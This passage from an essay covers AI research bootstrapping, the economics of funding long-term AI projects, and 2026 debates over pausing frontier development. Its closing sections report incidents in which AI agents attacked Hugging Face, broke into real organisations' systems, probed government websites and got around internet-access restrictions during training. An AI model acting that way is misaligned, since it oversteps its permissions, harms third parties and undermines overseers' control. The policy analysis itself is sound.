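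Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small at today's pace, and it supports Hanson's view, in his dispute with Yudkowsky, that gains spread. But if progress were ten times as fast and competitors still took four months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by the equivalent of 40 months of today's progress. Yudkowsky could therefore still be right that the leader pulls far ahead, even if Hanson is right that ideas spread quickly.

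Secrecy would widen the gap further. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 people interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use. The interviewees worried most often about concentrated power and rapid, secret progress.

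### Inspectors and speed limits

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments act before an explosion begins, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide spending between people and computing. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, much as American nuclear inspectors work at power stations. These measures would be useful even if Naam is right, since he also says better data are needed.

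Their other proposals would restrict companies more:

- Companies would have to meet safety requirements before continuing to develop or use a system.
- Some automated research would take place on computers with no connection to outside networks.
- Governments would prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres.
- Countries would develop methods of checking that others were keeping to any agreement to slow down.
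- Governments would make emergency plans and fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also suggests a "speed limit" on how much AI ability can rise in a given period. Such a limit would need a reliable measure of ability. Existing indices mostly cover tasks that a program can grade, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at persuasion or planning. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured.

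The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over whether regulators should set "red lines" for AI development, but almost all favoured greater transparency.

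## Who pays for research whose results come late

Pitrat doubted that anyone would pay for the slow early part of a bootstrap. Such work may be hard to fund because universities judge researchers by how often they publish, and funding bodies usually award grants for a few years at a time. Companies value early returns more than late ones, and competitors can copy their discoveries. Yet several organisations did pay for long bootstrapping projects. Since about 2023, AI companies have spent so much on systems that help build AI that many people now worry the companies are going too fast.

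### Pitrat's complaint

Starynkevitch lists Pitrat's complaint about toy demonstrations under the phrase "publish or perish". A researcher who must publish regularly does better building many small programs than one large system that takes decades.

In an April 2018 article for *Bulletin No 100*, from the journal of the French AI association (AFIA), Pitrat wrote that he was not convinced bootstrapping would receive all the effort it requires. He expected AI systems for particular tasks to keep succeeding, which would give people little reason to take another direction whose results "will only be visible in the very long term".

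He also thought other researchers could not really judge a bootstrap until it was finished. Most AI programs get better results as their developers improve them. In a bootstrap, the results may stay the same while humans supply less of the knowledge behind them. If CAIA replaced one of Pitrat's modules with its own and the new module worked equally well, he had made progress, but only he could see it. Reviewers could hardly read the system's 14,000 rules to check. They might also object to its unpolished parts, because Pitrat saw no point in perfecting a module that would run once, produce its replacement and then disappear.

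That conclusion is too strong. If the human share of the knowledge is shrinking, a researcher can measure the decline and publish the figures. Pitrat also wrote in the same article that the modules CAIA created often gave better results than the ones he had written. A table of those comparisons would have given reviewers something to evaluate.

Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (FR)*, report Jacques Pitrat's view that a system like CAIA takes at least half of a researcher's time for many years, which fits badly with a modern career in public research. They add that he distrusted how conferences choose papers. He thought that requiring a paper to satisfy every criterion discourages risk, and he would have preferred conferences to accept a paper for one great strength.

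Suppose a conference has three independent requirements. A conventional paper has an 80% chance of meeting each, and an unusual one has a 40% chance. If papers must meet all three, the conference accepts 51% of the conventional papers and 6% of the unusual ones. If they need to meet only one, as under Pitrat's rule, it accepts 99% and 78%. The rule would greatly help unusual work, but the conference would also accept about half of the poor papers with a 20% chance of meeting each requirement.

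Pitrat escaped most of these pressures. The CNRS paid him until he retired in 2000, and he led a team on metaknowledge at LAFORIA, a computing laboratory in Paris. He was secure enough never to put his name on his doctoral students' papers. A public institution thus supported the slow part of his bootstrap by giving him a permanent job and letting him choose his subject. Younger researchers without such a job would have found it much harder to join him.

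### What a distant payoff is worth today

A company that can earn 10% a year on other investments will not pay 100 today for 100 in thirty years. To find what a future payoff is worth now, it divides by the growth it could have had elsewhere:

present value = payoff / (1 + i)<sup>n</sup>,

where i is the yearly rate and n is the number of years. For a payoff of 100, this gives:

| Years until the payoff | Worth today at 3% a year | Worth today at 10% a year |
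|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 39 |
| 30 | 41 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.007 |

Governments often use a rate near the lower one for public projects, and investors in risky companies expect at least the higher one. Pitrat worked on CAIA for about thirty years and expected his hopes for AI to take a century. At 10%, a company should pay almost nothing for a benefit a century away, even if it is certain to arrive.

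The payoff is also uncertain, and the company may not receive all of it. Suppose the project has a one in ten chance of success and the company would capture a fifth of the benefit. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth about 0.1 to the company. It is worth about 4 to a government that counts everyone's benefit and discounts at 3%. If the project costs 1, it is worth funding for the government but not for the company.

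Richard Nelson gave one reason why the company captures so little of the benefit. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), he argued that basic research often produces results its sponsor did not expect, which may be useful in a field where the sponsor does no business. He expected companies with many different products to fund more basic research, since they are more likely to be able to use the results.

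In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Arrow thought the market would reward basic research especially badly when its only use is to help other people make inventions. The early stages of a bootstrap are an extreme example. A better method for finding heuristics is useful only to people looking for heuristics, and any rival who learns the method can use it too.

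These arguments show that companies will fund too little basic research in general, but not that any particular project deserves money. An investor who turns down a bootstrapping project may be ignoring its benefits to other people, or may have correctly judged that it won't work.

### UberTool

Robin Hanson described the investor's problem in a short 2008 essay, *Fund UberTool?* People use tools to make other tools, and sometimes a group of tools can be used to improve one another in a circle. Hanson imagines a venture capitalist receiving a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found such a group and wants millions of dollars to improve it. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are far below everyone else's, and then take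 over most industries.

Research with a distant payoff can still be worth funding if the payoff is big enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting thirty years divides the payoff's value by about 17. If success would be worth $10 trillion in thirty years, it is worth about $570 billion today, so even one chance in 10,000 would justify investing $57 million.

Hanson therefore asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An investor who accepted one chance in 10,000 only because the payoff would be enormous would have to fund every inventor who promised an enormous payoff.

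UberTool's secrecy makes this worse. An ordinary company's sales are evidence that its product works, but UberTool plans to sell almost nothing until the end. It could still show investors that its toolmakers need less time for each improvement than they did a year ago. Without such evidence, we can't tell from investors' refusal to fund it whether they are too impatient.

### Engelbart's laboratory

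In a second essay, *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson named one serious attempt to carry out such a plan, by Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In a 1962 report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He wanted the first users to be the people who built the system, so that each improvement would help them make the next, a strategy he called bootstrapping. He wanted to improve a team of people along with their tools, whereas Pitrat wanted to hand people's work over to a program.

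Engelbart's laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center, built a system called NLS and used it for its own programming, planning and writing. The American government provided most of the money, through the defence research agency ARPA, NASA and the Air Force. In December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand people in San Francisco. He demonstrated the mouse, which his laboratory had invented, and links between documents. Two people in different places also edited the same text while seeing each other on the screen.

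Although six years of work had produced results that anyone could see, the laboratory declined during the 1970s. Several of its best people left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, ARPA's support dwindled, and SRI sold NLS to Tymshare in 1977. Historians give several reasons for the decline. Congress had pressed the military to fund only research with a clear military use, NLS was hard to learn, and some of the staff preferred small personal computers to Engelbart's large shared one.

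Hanson drew a more discouraging lesson from Engelbart's experience. Engelbart understood much of what makes computers useful to a team today, but his own team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought seeing a modern computer would hardly have helped Engelbart, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates over time.

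This reading is reasonable, though it rests on Hanson's impression of the team's productivity, not on a measurement. If the laboratory had been getting faster every year, its funders and staff would have had a strong reason to stay. More money might have kept the work going without producing any acceleration. Engelbart disagreed and went on promoting the strategy for decades. He founded the Bootstrap Institute in 1988 and complained that organisations invest in improving their products but hardly ever in getting better at improving.

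The mouse also illustrates Arrow's problem. SRI held the patent and, by Engelbart's account, licensed it to Apple for about $40,000. Companies later sold hundreds of millions of mice, and SRI got almost none of the money. Government funding made sense for this work because the public benefited far more than the laboratory did.

### The companies that paid for Cyc

Lenat's Cyc had more patient funders than we would expect from the incentive argument. The project began in 1984 at MCC, a consortium of American computer and electronics companies. They had founded MCC soon after Japan announced a large national programme to build a new generation of intelligent computers, because they were afraid of falling behind. A consortium partly solves the problem of copying, because the companies most likely to copy a result share its cost in advance.

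MCC supported Cyc for ten years. After the project became the company Cycorp, its money came largely from contracts, many of them with American defence and intelligence agencies, and later also from work for businesses. By Liu's figures, Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $100,000 per person-year. Over nearly four decades, the total averages about $5 million a year, which is little for a modern AI company but a lot for a single research project.

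Lack of money can't explain why Cyc never began to teach itself, since the project received about as much work as Lenat had asked for. The source of the money may have mattered more. When a customer pays for a system that detects insider dealing, the staff who build it have less time to make Cyc learn. But Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the contracts distracted the company.

### EDF and Pitrat's team

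EDF's support for Pitrat's team also began with practical needs. In the 1980s the electricity company had several dozen engineers and doctoral students working on AI. One of them, Dormoy, was hired in 1983 to write a thesis and told to "do something for nuclear power stations". One of EDF's experimental systems, at the Bugey nuclear plant, explained to operators what was happening when a single fault set off many alarms.

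As these groups multiplied, EDF's managers wanted them to cooperate, and in 1989 they encouraged Dormoy to start a seminar as neutral ground. He brought in IBM and Renault, and the three companies had a budget to invite researchers from around the world. Up to 250 people came. The speakers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, could talk as long as they liked about any part of their work.

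Enthusiasm for commercial AI then faded, and the joint seminar lost momentum. EDF agreed to keep paying for a smaller seminar with Pitrat's laboratory, held about once a month, which covered biology and animal behaviour as well as AI. It also supported the team's annual three-day meeting, held from 1994 on the island of Berder in Brittany. In return, EDF's researchers could attend, and the company received an annual volume of the team's results. At each meeting, Pitrat reported on the progress of his bootstrap and complained freely about how hard it was.

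Dormoy thinks this arrangement largely protected the team from the race to publish. Each member had to give a substantial account of a year's work but didn't have to turn it into a paper before it was ready. Pitrat wanted something close to this from institutions, and an electricity company provided it for years after AI had gone out of fashion.

But the money Dormoy describes paid for seminars, guests and meetings, not for programmers to work on CAIA. In a 2020 talk at Pitrat's memorial seminar, he asked whether funding the team had been a good idea, and he later explained that the question was partly ironic because the sums were modest. EDF's support shows that a company will pay a little for research with distant results when it gets contacts, training and ideas in the meantime, but not that a company would have paid for a large bootstrap.

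Companies of the period spent more freely on AI that helped them immediately. Quinqueton mentions XCon, a profitable expert system that the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines. Pitrat had expected this preference for quick successes. He wrote in his AFIA article that a bootstrap could also produce useful results along the way, but he did not suggest selling them to pay for the next stage.

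### What changed when the early versions began to sell

The developers of language models can sell each version while they work on the next. These sales can make a project worthwhile even if they don't cover its costs and the final payoff is just as far away. Suppose a project costs 1 a year for thirty years and pays 100 at the end. At a discount rate of 10%, the costs are worth 9.4 today and the payoff 5.7, so a company would lose 3.7 by starting. If it can also sell the unfinished versions for 0.5 a year, those sales are worth 4.7 today, and the loss becomes a profit of 1.

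Copying also does less harm when research pays off quickly. If a company can sell a new model within weeks of finishing it, a lead of a few months may be enough to recover much of the cost. Any rival who learns the company's methods during a thirty-year wait can share the reward.

Donors and large companies funded AI research before there was much to sell. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from donors, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of research on games. Dormoy counts this support as a rare exception, but it would not have surprised Nelson, because a company with as many products as Google can use almost any advance in AI.

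After ChatGPT, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Investors still supplied much of the money, and in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion more. Sales also help the company raise money, because they give investors the evidence that UberTool could not offer. If customers pay for one model, that is a reason to think they will pay for a better one.

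Pitrat's argument about incentives was therefore sound for a system like CAIA, whose skill at managing its own rules had no market, but not for every bootstrap. Programming is useful both to customers and to the people building the next model, so a company can improve this skill in order to sell it and get help with its own research as a by-product.

### The incentive to go too fast

When early versions sell well, competition can lead companies to move faster than is good for society. Part of what a company gains by being first is customers it takes from a rival, which is no gain to society. An accident may also harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. AI companies may therefore hurry too much, whereas the companies Arrow described invested too little because others would get much of the benefit.

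A company that sees the danger may still be unable to slow down by itself. Suppose two companies each earn 6 if both take time for safety checks. If only one hurries, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both hurry, accidents and wasted effort leave each with 3. Each company earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 instead of 6. These numbers are invented, and a company that expected an accident to ruin it would choose differently. But the example shows why a promise to slow down is easier to keep when rivals have made it too.

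Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reports that the company dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by a company that is level with its rivals might only change which company develops the technology first. But if every company reasons this way, only a company that is far ahead will pause.

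In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

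The first step costs the least, since a company can let in evaluators without giving up any sales. The second would directly address the problem of the two companies, but rivals would have to agree on a pace and have a way to check it. METR estimated that in October, a month after the essay appeared, Anthropic's own progress was about twice as fast as before. Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown, so this is not necessarily hypocritical, but it shows how little a call to slow down achieves unless companies slow down together.

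Both companies had already stopped some of their work after safety problems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

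OpenAI went further after an incident on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. AP connected the pause with earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

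These pauses show that a company can stop even in a race. But they followed failures that had become embarrassing or expensive for the company, and most of the earlier ones lasted only weeks. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop over a risk that falls mainly on other people or has not yet caused an incident.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving such delays to each company, provided each has enough reason to make them. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.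 A company that broke it to get ahead would risk its reputation, but nobody could enforce the agreement in court.
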